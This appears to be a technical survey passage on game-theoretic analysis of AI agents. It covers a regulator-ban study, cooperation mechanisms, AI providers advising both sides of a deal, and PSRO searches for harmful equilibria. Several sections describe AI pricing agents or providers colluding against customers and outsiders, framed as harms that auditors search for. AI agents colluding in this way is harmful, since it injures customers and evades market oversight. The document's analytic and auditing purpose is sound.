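The Poisoned Apple rate rose for every combination of game and objective when the regulator could ban one model as well as set the rules, even though a ban seems an obvious remedy. The rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining under the fairness objective, and from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion under the efficiency objective.

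The regulator now chooses the rules and the ban together. With eight sets of rules and five models, it has 48 options instead of 8, and a release is more likely to change which option is best.

The regulator may be unable to undo the release by banning the new model, because it may already be using its only ban. Suppose it has banned model D when model E comes out. To restore the old situation, it would have to ban both, but it can ban only one. The fairest option might now be to ban model C and change the rules, which could move money from Bob to Alice even if nobody then uses E.

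Part of the increase may come from the definition. If the regulator responds to a release by banning the new model, nobody can use it, so one of the three conditions is met automatically.

The regulator can leave its power to ban unused, so for any given set of models, having that power never lowers its fairness score. A higher rate therefore doesn't show that the power is harmful. The rate measures how often opposing changes in payoff follow this pattern, not how large they are. It eventually falls as the regulator gets more bans and can remove the models that pose a threat, although in persuasion under efficiency the effect persists until there are hardly any models left to choose from.

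The study has only two players, and its regulator knows every payoff in advance. Nobody in it decides whether to release a model, so it doesn't show that a company would find the manipulation worthwhile. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Shapira and colleagues also say that benchmark data can't show that the effect has happened in a real market. Transaction logs alone wouldn't be enough to establish whether it has, because they don't show what would have happened under different models or rules.

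### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues studied rules meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents. They used four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests with another, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers have a reason to undercut each other. They instructed each model to maximise its own points.

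They tested four kinds of mechanism, which are easiest to explain with the prisoner's dilemma:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. If a single defection ended cooperation for good, a defector could expect 3 points now and 4 later, while a player who kept cooperating could expect 10.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, and each player sees its new partner's record. In one version it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
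- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator. It might, for example, cooperate for both if both do so and defect for a player who does so alone.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a defector must pay 2 to an opponent who cooperates, defecting earns 1 whatever the opponent does, and cooperating earns 2.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues then averaged payoffs over all match-ups, and also simulated users gradually moving to the models that earn more, using the replicator dynamics described earlier. The simulation began with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

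| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, users abandoned the more cooperative models and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, users moved to models that cooperated reliably with one another, and payoffs rose. Mediation initially produced lower payoffs than contracts, largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator, but it caught up as those two models lost users. The reputation rows have no second figure because partners change every round, so the researchers could not sensibly build a meta-game from pairs of models.

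These results depend on the starting population. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium (for reputation, in the version with fuller records), but they note that it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. Their simulation started from an equal mix of six models. A population of unconditional defectors might not change, since a lone cooperative model would have nobody to cooperate with. The delegates also included no model fine-tuned to exploit the others, and each match-up ran only three times.

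Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude. Two shops could, for example, sign a contract that penalises price cuts.

### One adviser on both sides

In the games so far, the users have been the players, and the company behind each AI model has had no interest in who wins. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if the company does have an interest. In its theoretical model, a few AI providers each advise a large population of clients, who meet at random in many copies of the same game and follow the advice. Each provider chooses its advice to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

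If every provider advises clients in only one role, such as buyers or sellers, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, because no provider has two clients in the same deal that it could gain by coordinating. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises more than one role in the same interaction.

The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with losses. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 5 and a lone defector loses nothing. Independent players would all defect and lose 4. Suppose one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect, because they mostly meet cooperators. On average, the large provider's clients lose 0.9 ×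 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, and the small provider's lose 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

Everyone does better than under universal defection, but only as long as the clients follow the advice. A client of the large provider who ignored it and defected would lose 0.4 instead of 2.3. Clients could also leave for the smaller provider, but the model rules this out by fixing each provider's share. Being large isn't a disadvantage in every game. In a game that rewards whichever choice the majority makes, the larger provider's clients do better, and in one that rewards groups of exactly four, a medium-sized provider does best.

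Shaki and colleagues prove that when the game repeats and providers care enough about the future, they can come as close as they like to any achievable combination of payoffs in which each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The result is an ε-equilibrium, so a provider may still gain a little by changing its strategy. The theorem covers mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also collusion against outsiders.

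The hardest part of the proof is identifying which provider to punish. Providers observe what clients do but not who advised them, so any provider could have caused a small excess of defections. In the paper's solution, the providers take turns under review, and the one under review makes occasional test moves at random times. If a deviation is larger than that provider could have caused alone, another provider must be responsible, and the review moves on to the next one. It's unclear whether real providers would arrive at such an elaborate scheme.

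Shaki and colleagues present their work as a theory about a possible future. Providers today generally train a model to be useful to each user separately, so the users are the players. If a provider sets the behaviour of agents on several sides of the same deal and optimises their combined results, it should count as one player, like a company that owns several agents. The choice of players can change whether an outcome is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with two providers, cooperation has a regret of 1.9 if the clients are the players and zero if the providers are.

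Online advertising already has some of this structure. Advertisers set budgets and goals, but a small number of platforms do most of the bidding, and one platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same slot. In the earlier auction with five bidders, low bidding by all five was not an equilibrium, because one bidder could gain by raising its fraction alone. A platform that bid for all five would also count the other four bidders' losses from that move, and it might well keep all five fractions at 0.3, which would reduce the seller's revenue.

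## Policy-space response oracles: adding strategies by best response

The payoff tables described so far contained only strategies that somebody had thought to include, such as three bidding fractions or 13 language models. A harmful pattern that depends on a program nobody has written yet can't appear in such a table. One remedy is to train new strategies to do well against those already in the table, then add them to it. The network security study had an outer loop of this kind, and later methods made the loop the main part of the analysis.

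### From double oracle to PSRO

The basic algorithm is the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003. They treated planning when an adversary controls the costs as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The game had too many strategies to list. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response to whatever the opponents are doing, and the method uses one for each player. It starts with a short list of strategies per player and finds an equilibrium of that small game. Each oracle then searches the full game for a best response to the equilibrium, and the method adds the results to the lists and repeats. If the lists already contain both best responses, neither player can gain by switching, so the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full one.

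Exact best responses are practical to compute only in fairly simple games. Wellman and colleagues describe early work on trading that used approximate ones. In 2006, Phelps and co-authors evolved new bidding strategies with a genetic algorithm, and a few years later Schvartzman and Wellman trained them with reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. Both produced strategies that outperformed earlier hand-written ones.

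Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a general algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). "Policy" is the word for a strategy in reinforcement learning. PSRO trains neural networks as its best responses, estimates payoffs by simulation, and lets the analyst decide which mixture of opponents the new strategies should train against. The component that picks this mixture is the meta-solver. In outline:

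```
start with one or more strategies for each player
simulate every profile and record the average payoffs
repeat:
    the meta-solver picks a mixture σ from the payoff table
    for each player i:
        train a new strategy against opponents drawn from σ₋ᵢ
    stop if no new strategy earns its player more than σ does
    add the new strategies to the lists
    simulate the profiles still missing from the table
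```

In practice, analysts also stop when the gains fall below a threshold or when time runs out.

Before each practice game, the program draws a strategy for each opponent from the mixture and keeps it fixed. Since the opponents don't learn during training, the new strategy faces a stable environment, and any standard single-agent reinforcement-learning method will work. This avoids the endless cycling that can occur when several agents learn at once.

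Adding a strategy also means filling in more of the table. With two players, going from three to four strategies each adds seven profiles, and the number grows much faster with more players.

### A trace with four strategies

The order in which strategies enter the table can make a large difference, as a small game by Jordan and co-authors shows. It has two players in identical positions, and each chooses one of four strategies. A player's payoffs are:

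| Own strategy | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 | Opponent plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose an analyst adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1 in the table, both players use it and get 1. Switching to strategy 4 would earn 4, so the regret in the full game is 3. After strategy 2 is added, both players use it and get 2, but switching to strategy 4 would earn 6, so the regret rises to 4. After strategy 3 is added, they get 3 and could get 8, so the regret rises to 5. Each addition moves the analyst further from an equilibrium until strategy 4 is added and the regret drops to zero.

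The double oracle method also starts with strategy 1 but checks all four possible responses to it. Strategy 4 earns the most, so the method adds it to the table next. In the game with strategies 1 and 4, both players use strategy 4. The best response to strategy 4 is strategy 4 itself, so the search stops without adding strategies 2 and 3.

The example is easy because strategy 4 is the best response to everything, so the search would find it from any starting point. The example also depends on the oracle being exact. If the oracle is a learning program that stops at the first small improvement it finds, it might respond to strategy 1 with 2, and then to 2 with 3, which is the slow order again. Each new strategy would earn only 1 more than the last, so the analyst would estimate the regret at 1 both times, when the true regret was 3 and then 4. If the program then failed to find strategy 4,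 the search would stop at strategy 3 with an estimated regret of zero and a true regret of 5.

### Choosing the opponents to train against

The meta-solver determines which opponents a new strategy meets in training. For example, take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If the list contains only rock, the first response is paper.

If the meta-solver picks a Nash equilibrium, it chooses paper, which beats rock, and the next response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response gains against that mix, so the search stops. If the meta-solver always picks the latest strategy, the search cycles endlessly from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. If it weights all the strategies found so far equally, the response to rock and paper is paper again, which earns 0.5 while scissors earns 0. Scissors becomes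 the clear best response only after the search has found paper three times.

| Meta-solver | Opponents met in training | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Latest strategy only | The newest strategy of each opponent | Finds counters quickly but can go round in circles |
| Uniform | Every strategy found so far, equally often | Broad but slow, because weak old strategies keep their weight |
| Nash equilibrium | The strategies used in one equilibrium of the table | Tests that equilibrium hard and ignores strategies outside it |
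| Projected replicator dynamics | A mixture in which every strategy keeps a minimum share | Less likely to specialise against one equilibrium |
| Correlated equilibrium | Profiles drawn jointly for all players | Can explore coordination that independent mixtures rule out |

Lanctot and colleagues introduced projected replicator dynamics because they expected responses to a Nash equilibrium to be too specialised. A strategy trained only against the equilibrium may play badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches. Their solver therefore gives each strategy a probability of at least γ divided by the number of strategies. In their poker tests, a γ of 0.4 worked best for approaching equilibrium. With ten strategies, that value gives each one at least a 4% chance of being the opponent.

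They also measured how badly agents can specialise without such precautions. In their game of laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. They trained pairs of agents together in several separate runs, then paired agents from different runs. On one small map, the average combined score fell from 30.4 with the original partner to 20.0 with a stranger. On a map where the agents could see less, it fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 72%. For agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, the losses on the two maps were 5.5% and 15%. When the agents only had to gather apples, which takes little coordination, the loss was under 1% with either method. The agents that trained in pairs had adapted to one partner, much as the two language-model drivers had adapted to one country's rules.

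The correlated-equilibrium solver comes from a 2021 paper by Marris and co-authors. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes that paper as a reaction to how hard Nash equilibria are to compute outside zero-sum games. A table usually has many correlated equilibria. Marris and co-authors pick the one that spreads probability most widely, as measured by one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and prove that the search converges to a correlated equilibrium. An analyst looking for harm could instead train against the correlated equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, which a linear program can find in the table.

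Another solver, α-Rank, scores profiles by how an evolving population would move between them. With a suitably modified oracle, the search converges to a set of profiles that the population keeps moving among, so α-Rank may be better suited to behaviour that never settles, such as traffic shifting back and forth between two roads.

According to Wellman and colleagues, nobody knows in general which meta-solver is best for a given game. In one simple auction, even adding random strategies made the search much faster than responding to the Nash equilibrium alone. Comparisons can also mislead if each method is judged by the regret of its own mixture. For example, the rock-paper-scissors search that trains against the latest strategy never settles on a mixture, but after two rounds its list contains every strategy needed for the equilibrium. A fair test applies the same solver to each method's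 list of strategies.

### What the search guarantees

In a finite game with exact oracles, PSRO with a Nash meta-solver always reaches an equilibrium, for any number of players and any payoffs. Each round either adds a strategy that wasn't on the lists or stops, and there are only finitely many strategies to add. But it may take a long time. In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO needs every strategy in the game, and Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the double oracle method needs exponentially many rounds in some games.

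Learned oracles weaken the guarantee. Bighashdel and colleagues note that convergence still holds if the oracle has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, but an analyst can't verify this for a neural network. The gain from a trained response is also only a lower bound on the true regret, as in the four-strategy game with the weak oracle. Some researchers call a profile that survives such a search a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that no one found a profitable deviation with the computing power they had. An analyst looking for harmful equilibria could therefore raise a false alarm about a profile from which a better-trained agent would deviate.

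Games with more than two players or with non-zero-sum payoffs cause further problems, even with exact oracles. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, so finding one is enough to determine the game's value. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the other players follow a different equilibrium. Equilibria may also differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a search that stops at the first one it finds may miss a harmful one.

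The payoff table also becomes harder to solve. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table in polynomial time, but no comparably fast method is known for general payoffs. Most PSRO research looks for a single equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues suggest computing every equilibrium of the table in each round and training responses to all of them. This would require far more computation, and they list the problem as open.

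### Language models as oracles

Training a neural network as a best response can take millions of simulated games, and the result is hard to interpret. A language model can instead write the new strategy as a prompt or a program.

Choosing a prompt is the closest match to choosing a delegate, because a firm can easily change how its agent behaves by rewriting the prompt. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp et al., 2024) models negotiations and debates as formal games and uses PSRO, among other methods, to generate strategic instructions for the language model that does the talking, so a best response is a piece of text.

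In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs to play a game. In each round, the model received the rules, the required program format, and the code or a summary of the opponents in the current equilibrium, then wrote a program to beat them. The researchers compared a single attempt with two ways of improving it. In the first, they gave the model the program's score and asked it to rewrite a losing program, up to ten times. In the second, they used AlphaEvolve, which maintains a population of programs, has a language model modify them, and favours the versions that score well.

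They ran the method for 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws each, then tested the final mixtures against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. Playing at random is an equilibrium strategy but gains no advantage over predictable opponents, so a good program must detect patterns without becoming predictable itself.

| How the strategies were made | Average score | Loss to the most damaging opponent |
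|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Repeated rewriting, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| One attempt, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The third row shows why the best-response step matters. A model given no information about its opponents wrote programs that did well on average, but at least one opponent beat them badly. Training against the equilibrium mostly removed that weakness. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative, because random play would average about zero, comfortably above that baseline.

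They also tested matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, a simplified poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The AlphaEvolve strategies averaged 49.3, compared with 39.8 for a near-perfect equilibrium strategy, because they won more against a weak opponent that always calls. In direct play, they lost 4.4 to the equilibrium strategy. The test used only three opponents, so a specially trained opponent could win at least 4.4.

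The programs are readable and include comments. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether a raise is worthwhile. It bluffs constantly against an opponent that always folds, and raises only with strong cards against one that always calls. Readable code could help in a search for harm. If PSRO produced a pricing program that punished rivals for cutting prices, an auditor could find the rule in the code instead of inferring it from thousands of simulated sales.

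Both games tested are two-player and zero-sum. Hennes and colleagues expect the method to carry over directly to other games, though they are less sure about games where an agent must process a lot of information. They also acknowledge that the model's training data probably covered rock-paper-scissors strategies, although the model still had to write a response to a particular set of opponents.

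### Sharing experience between players

PSRO normally trains each player's response separately, so a ten-player game requires ten training runs per round, each simulating all ten players. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead records one set of games between the current strategies and uses it to train every player's response.

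The recordings contain only what the current strategies do. If no firm in the data ever undercuts its rivals, a learner has no evidence about what undercutting would earn. In Leduc poker, the simple version of the method stopped improving well short of standard PSRO's performance. The most successful remedy was to have each player follow its new, partly trained response half the time during data collection. The recordings then covered the moves that mattered most and gave some indication of how the opponents were about to change.

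With this remedy, the method nearly matched standard PSRO in Leduc poker using half as many training games (1 million instead of 2 million over 100 rounds). Returning to separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap and raised the total to only about 1.1 million. The saving should be larger with more players, since they can all use the same recordings. However, the tests had only two sides. Even in the three other games, where agents chase or obstruct one another, the researchers treated the agents as two opposing teams.

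They also prove that the final regret is at most ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the error of the oracle, R is the range of possible payoffs and δ is the share of the time that players depart from the current mixture. The proof covers only two-player zero-sum games. At the setting that worked best, δ = 0.5, the bound is ε + R, which is uninformative because no profile can have a regret above R. With δ at 0.1 the bound would be ε + 0.2R, which is more useful but still loose.

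### Judging the whole list

In the four-strategy game, the regret rose because the analyst always moved to the equilibrium of the current table. An analyst who kept the least exploitable mixture would have stayed with strategy 1, with a regret of 3, until strategy 4 was added. Population exploitability is the smallest regret against the full game that any mixture of the listed strategies can achieve, and it never rises as the list grows.

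Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use this measure to decide which strategies to add. They first prove a limit on meta-solvers that use only the current table, such as the uniform and Nash solvers. For any such solver and any number N, there is a two-player zero-sum game with N strategies in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games, a solver with the right information about the full game needs far fewer rounds. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses just one of them, it needs at most three rounds, while a solver that uses only the current table needs at least 99.

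Such a solver isn't available in practice, so Global PSRO approximates one. In each round it trains several candidate responses against different mixtures, estimates how exploitable the list would be with each candidate added, and keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate. A single neural network represents all the candidates, which reduces the computation needed. The 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid simultaneously for prizes, is too large to measure exploitability exactly. After about 154 million simulated steps, the estimated exploitability was 0.046 with Global PSRO, 0.193 with a Nash solver and 0.132 with the best of the other methods. In Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, a Nash solver did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

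The Goofspiel figures come from a more thorough run of the same kind of procedure that Global PSRO uses to choose its strategies, so any blind spot in that procedure would affect both. A search for harmful equilibria that is guided by population exploitability could also stop too early. In the driver example, a list that contains only "left" has zero population exploitability, because both drivers moving left is an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues leave non-zero-sum games to future work, mainly because the measure is much harder to compute there.

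### Meta-solvers written by a language model

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve the meta-solver. Starting from the uniform solver, a language model rewrote the code that picks the training mixture and the separate code that picks the final mixture. Each version was scored on how exploitable its results were in four small games. The winning solver, SHOR-PSRO, was complicated, so the researchers removed its parts one at a time. They found that several parts helped little or not at all on new games, and wrote a simpler solver, PM-PSRO, based on the remaining parts.

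The simple solver compares each strategy's payoff with the unweighted average across all strategies on the list. If three strategies earn 1, 2 and 6 against the current opponents, the average is 3 and the differences are −2, −1 and 3. The solver adds up these differences over many steps, gives probability only to strategies with a positive total, and averages the resulting mixtures. In the first step, all the probability goes to the third strategy. The opponents' mixtures change in the same way, so the probability may shift to another strategy later.

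Both solvers were among the top three on all 18 games tested, which included poker with three and four players. The evaluation used exact best responses and exact payoffs, so the results don't show how well the solvers would perform with the errors of trained networks and sampled payoffs. Both solvers also came from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and another run might have found different solvers.

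### Steering the search towards harm

Code-Space Response Oracles and Global PSRO have been tested only on two-player zero-sum games, and the joint-experience method only on games between two sides. The solvers from AlphaEvolve handled more players, but in poker the players still compete for a fixed total. When the total is fixed, every equilibrium has the same total payoff, so any harm from an equilibrium would have to fall on people outside the game. The tests therefore measure how quickly a method reaches an equilibrium, but not whether it finds the harmful ones when there are several.

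Changing what the oracle optimises may help find harmful equilibria. Wang and Wellman (2024) trained responses on goals other than the player's own payoff and, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, found that this strongly influenced which solutions the search reached. They wanted good outcomes, such as high total welfare, but the same approach could be used to search for harmful ones.

In the two-driver example, if the list contains only "left", an ordinary oracle returns "left" and the search stops. An oracle trained to minimize the total payoff would return "right", which blocks the road. Once both drivers have both options, the table also contains the equilibrium in which they toss coins and the road is blocked half the time. The altered goal affects only which strategies enter the table, and the analyst still tests for equilibrium with the drivers' real payoffs. The drawback is a longer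 list, because such an oracle will produce many destructive strategies that no driver would have a reason to use.

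## Equilibria the search misses and equilibria it invents

PSRO stops when no newly trained strategy earns its player more than the current mixture does. It is tempting to conclude that the system under study is safe. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The search ended at a profile with zero regret.
2. A profile with zero regret is a Nash equilibrium.
3. Agents that pursue their own interests settle into a Nash equilibrium.
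4. The profile that the search found has an acceptable outcome.

The conclusion is that the agents will settle into an acceptable outcome.

Some of the premises are doubtful. A trained oracle may overlook a better strategy, so the true regret may be above zero, and learning agents may never settle. But even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the search has examined only one equilibrium and the agents could end up in another. The conclusion also requires every other equilibrium to be acceptable, and zero regret at one profile is no evidence of that.

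The equilibrium selection problem is the question of which equilibrium the players will reach. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, point out that the definition of an equilibrium identifies the stable profiles but gives separate agents no way to agree on one. *A-PSRO* (2023), which proposes a search method for games with several equilibria, notes that different learning algorithms may converge to different ones. The equilibrium that PSRO reaches therefore depends partly on PSRO itself, and deployed agents that learn differently may reach a different one.

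### Compete or collude

Suppose two firms each choose a pricing program that either competes or colludes. Each firm's payoffs are:

| Own program | Other firm competes | Other firm colludes |
|---|---|---|
| Compete | 2 | 2 |
| Collude | 0 | 4 |

Customers lose 6 if both firms collude and nothing otherwise.

Switching alone cuts a firm's payoff from 2 to 0 if both compete and from 4 to 2 if both collude, so both profiles are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, which is fragile like the drivers' coin tosses, each firm colludes half the time and earns 2 on average whichever program it uses, while customers lose 1.5 on average.

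If PSRO starts with "compete" as each firm's only strategy, every meta-solver returns the same mixture because only one is possible. The oracle compares a payoff of 2 for competing with 0 for colluding and returns "compete", so the search stops with zero regret. If both firms start with "collude" instead, the oracle compares 4 for colluding with 2 for competing and returns "collude", so the search also stops with zero regret. Both results are correct, and a perfect oracle with unlimited computing power would produce the same ones. An analyst who ran only the first search would report that customers lose nothing in this market.

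The search can't get from one equilibrium to the other because a best response changes one player's strategy and holds the other's fixed. If only one firm switches to colluding, it gets 0, a loss of 2, so the oracle rejects the strategy. Each firm would gain 2 if both switched together, but the search never evaluates that move. Bighashdel and colleagues describe the general problem as a form of overfitting, in which the search finds one equilibrium without exploring enough of the strategy space to find others.

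### Starting in more places

The simplest remedy is to run the search many times from different starting points. Wellman and colleagues describe this as common practice for solving a payoff table with replicator dynamics. In the table above, the search leads to collusion if more than half the firms start out colluding, and to competition if fewer than half do. Implementations often start with equal shares, but here both programs then earn 2, so the shares never change and the solver returns the fragile mixture.

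New starting shares help only if both programs are already in the table. To find missing programs, the analyst has to restart PSRO itself with different initial strategies. Mismatched starts help here. If the first firm starts with "compete" and the second with "collude", each firm's best response is to copy the other, so after one round the table contains both programs for both firms.

With real pricing programs, however, the analyst may have no colluding program to start from, and a randomly initialised neural network is unlikely to be one. If one start in 100 leads to the harmful equilibrium, the analyst needs about 300 independent starts for a 95% chance of seeing it, and about 3,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

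An analyst who simulates only part of the payoff table can miss equilibria even when all the strategies are on the list. The survey describes a search that stops once it has confirmed at least one equilibrium and has no candidates left to test, so it can easily miss others. In the survey's example with three interchangeable players and strategies A, B and C, the analyst has simulated nine of the ten distinct profiles. When everyone plays A, a player can gain only by switching to C; when everyone plays C, only by switching to B; and when everyone plays B, only by switching to A. The only equilibrium in which everyone plays the same way mixes all three strategies, and the analyst can't confirm it without the tenth profile, in which each player uses a different strategy.

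Finding one profile with limited regret can take very few simulations. Fearnley and co-authors showed this for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The analyst picks any strategy for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The second player plays its response, and the first player tosses a coin to choose between its original strategy and its new one. Each player is then best-responding at least half the time, so neither has a regret above 0.5. With 100 strategies per player, this takes 199 simulated profiles out of 10,000. A regret bound of half the payoff range is weak, but the example shows that a search can prove something about one profile while leaving most of the game unexamined.

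### Diversity, coalitions and harmful objectives

Another remedy is to reward new strategies for being different. Wellman and colleagues describe methods by Perez-Nieves and co-authors and by Yao and co-authors that train each response on a combination of payoff and diversity. Against a firm that competes, colluding earns 2 less than competing, so the oracle returns "collude" only if the diversity bonus is worth more than 2. An analyst doesn't know in advance how large the bonus has to be. If it's too small, the search still stops at once, and if it's too large, the list fills with strategies no firm would want.

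Colluding programs may also have to recognise each other. If the search gives the first firm a program that colludes after one signal and the second firm a program that waits for a different signal, the two never collude with each other, even though both firms' lists contain a colluder. The laser-tag agents in the previous section had a similar problem with partners from other training runs. When the players are interchangeable, a single shared list avoids this mismatch, because each program then also plays against a copy of itself.

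A coalition oracle addresses the cause more directly. It trains several players together as a single player, usually on their total payoff. When both firms start by competing, it moves them to "collude", which raises their total payoff from 4 to 8. The analyst adds these strategies to the lists and then tests the new profile with single-player deviations, because a joint gain isn't necessarily stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, the oracle would propose mutual cooperation and the single-player test would reject it.

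With many players, there are too many coalitions to train them all, so the analyst has to choose. Obvious candidates are agents that have the same owner or AI provider and agents that can send each other messages. Maximizing a coalition's total payoff may be the wrong goal, since the highest total could leave one member worse off and unwilling to take part.

Training a response to do harm worked in the two-driver example because a single driver can block the road, but it doesn't work here. Against a firm that competes, customers lose nothing whichever program the other firm uses, so an oracle trained to maximise their loss gets the same reward for every program and learns nothing. The oracle would need to control both firms or face an opponent that already colludes.

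Some methods for finding good equilibria could help find harmful ones when the victims are outside the game. *A-PSRO* searches for equilibria with Pareto-optimal payoffs, where no player could get more without another getting less. In the game of the two firms, collusion is the equilibrium that meets this condition. But the same method would steer the search away from equilibria that hurt the players themselves.

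### A screen by linear programming

Searching longer may find more equilibria, but it can't show that none are left. For a fixed payoff table, the correlated equilibria introduced earlier help with this problem, because they include every Nash equilibrium and a linear program can search them. Marris and colleagues note that such a program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If the objective is customers' losses instead, it finds the one that hurts customers most. If that equilibrium is acceptable, so is every Nash equilibrium of the empirical game, including those that no solver has found.

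The program has one variable for each profile and one constraint for each way a player could replace one strategy with another. For two players with 20 strategies each, that makes 400 variables and 760 constraints. This is a small problem for standard software, and solving it is far quicker than the exhaustive check described earlier.

With both pricing programs in the table, the screen immediately returns mutual collusion and a loss of 6. This result depends on the choice of objective. Marris and colleagues' own solver, which favours spreading probability evenly, would give each of the four profiles a probability of a quarter, and customers would lose only 1.5 on average. If the table contains only "compete", the worst correlated equilibrium is competition and the game passes the screen. The guarantee covers only the empirical game, not the full game, so a search for strategies still has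 to come before the screen.

The screen can also reject a game whose Nash equilibria are all acceptable. Marris and colleagues discuss two drivers at a crossing who can each go or wait. If each driver's payoff is −10 for a crash, 1 for going alone and 0 for waiting, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each goes with probability 1/11, so they crash in 1 of 121 encounters, or about 0.8%.

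A shared signal can make crashes more common. Suppose both drivers get the signal to go with probability 1/21, only the first with probability 10/21, and only the second with probability 10/21. A driver who gets the signal to go has a 10 in 11 chance of earning 1 and a 1 in 11 chance of losing 10. The average is zero, so waiting would be no better. A driver who gets the signal to wait knows that the other is going, so going too would cause a crash. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and the crash rate is about 4.8%.

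If the limit is 1%, every Nash equilibrium meets it, but the screen still returns a failure. A failure is therefore a reason to look more closely, not proof of a harmful Nash equilibrium. But if the agents share a signal, such as a common data feed, the higher figure may be the relevant one.

### Looking for a profitable deviation

A search can also report an equilibrium that doesn't exist, because the strategy that would break it is missing from the table. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wright, 2016) tested for this in a simulated stock market that Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman had studied. The market is a continuous double auction, in which a trade happens whenever a new order matches a waiting one. It has 25 ordinary traders and a market maker, who profits by acting as a middleman.

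Wah and Wellman had found equilibria among 13 hand-written rules for the ordinary traders. Under each rule, a trader demands a random profit from a set range, and takes the best price on offer if it gives a large enough part of that profit. On each visit to the market, a coin toss decides whether the trader has to buy or sell.

Wright trained one trader with reinforcement learning while keeping all the other agents at an equilibrium. The learner could vary its demands with current prices and the time left, which gave it many strategies outside the 13 rules. Wright also trained it against arbitrary mixtures of those rules, where an improvement was likely to exist, to check that it could find one. The table gives payoffs in three versions of the market, with the learner's best average from Q-learning and a 95% confidence interval.

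| Average visits per trader | Equilibrium | Learner against it | Arbitrary mixture | Learner against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7 | 65.6 ± 2.6 | 54.7 | 61.1 ± 2.7 |
| 2 | 231.9 | 242.2 ± 13 | 193.5 | 231.9 ± 13 |
| 5 | 426.7 | 422.7 ± 21 | 431.7 | 471.9 ± 21 |

The learner clearly beat all three arbitrary mixtures, but its results against the equilibria were within sampling error. This is good evidence that the equilibria had low regret even against a wider set of strategies. Modest gains are still possible, because the confidence intervals extend to 4% to 10% above the equilibrium payoffs. Payoffs in this market are extremely noisy. One learned strategy averaged about 61 over 100,000 runs, while single runs ranged from about −17,000 to 24,000.

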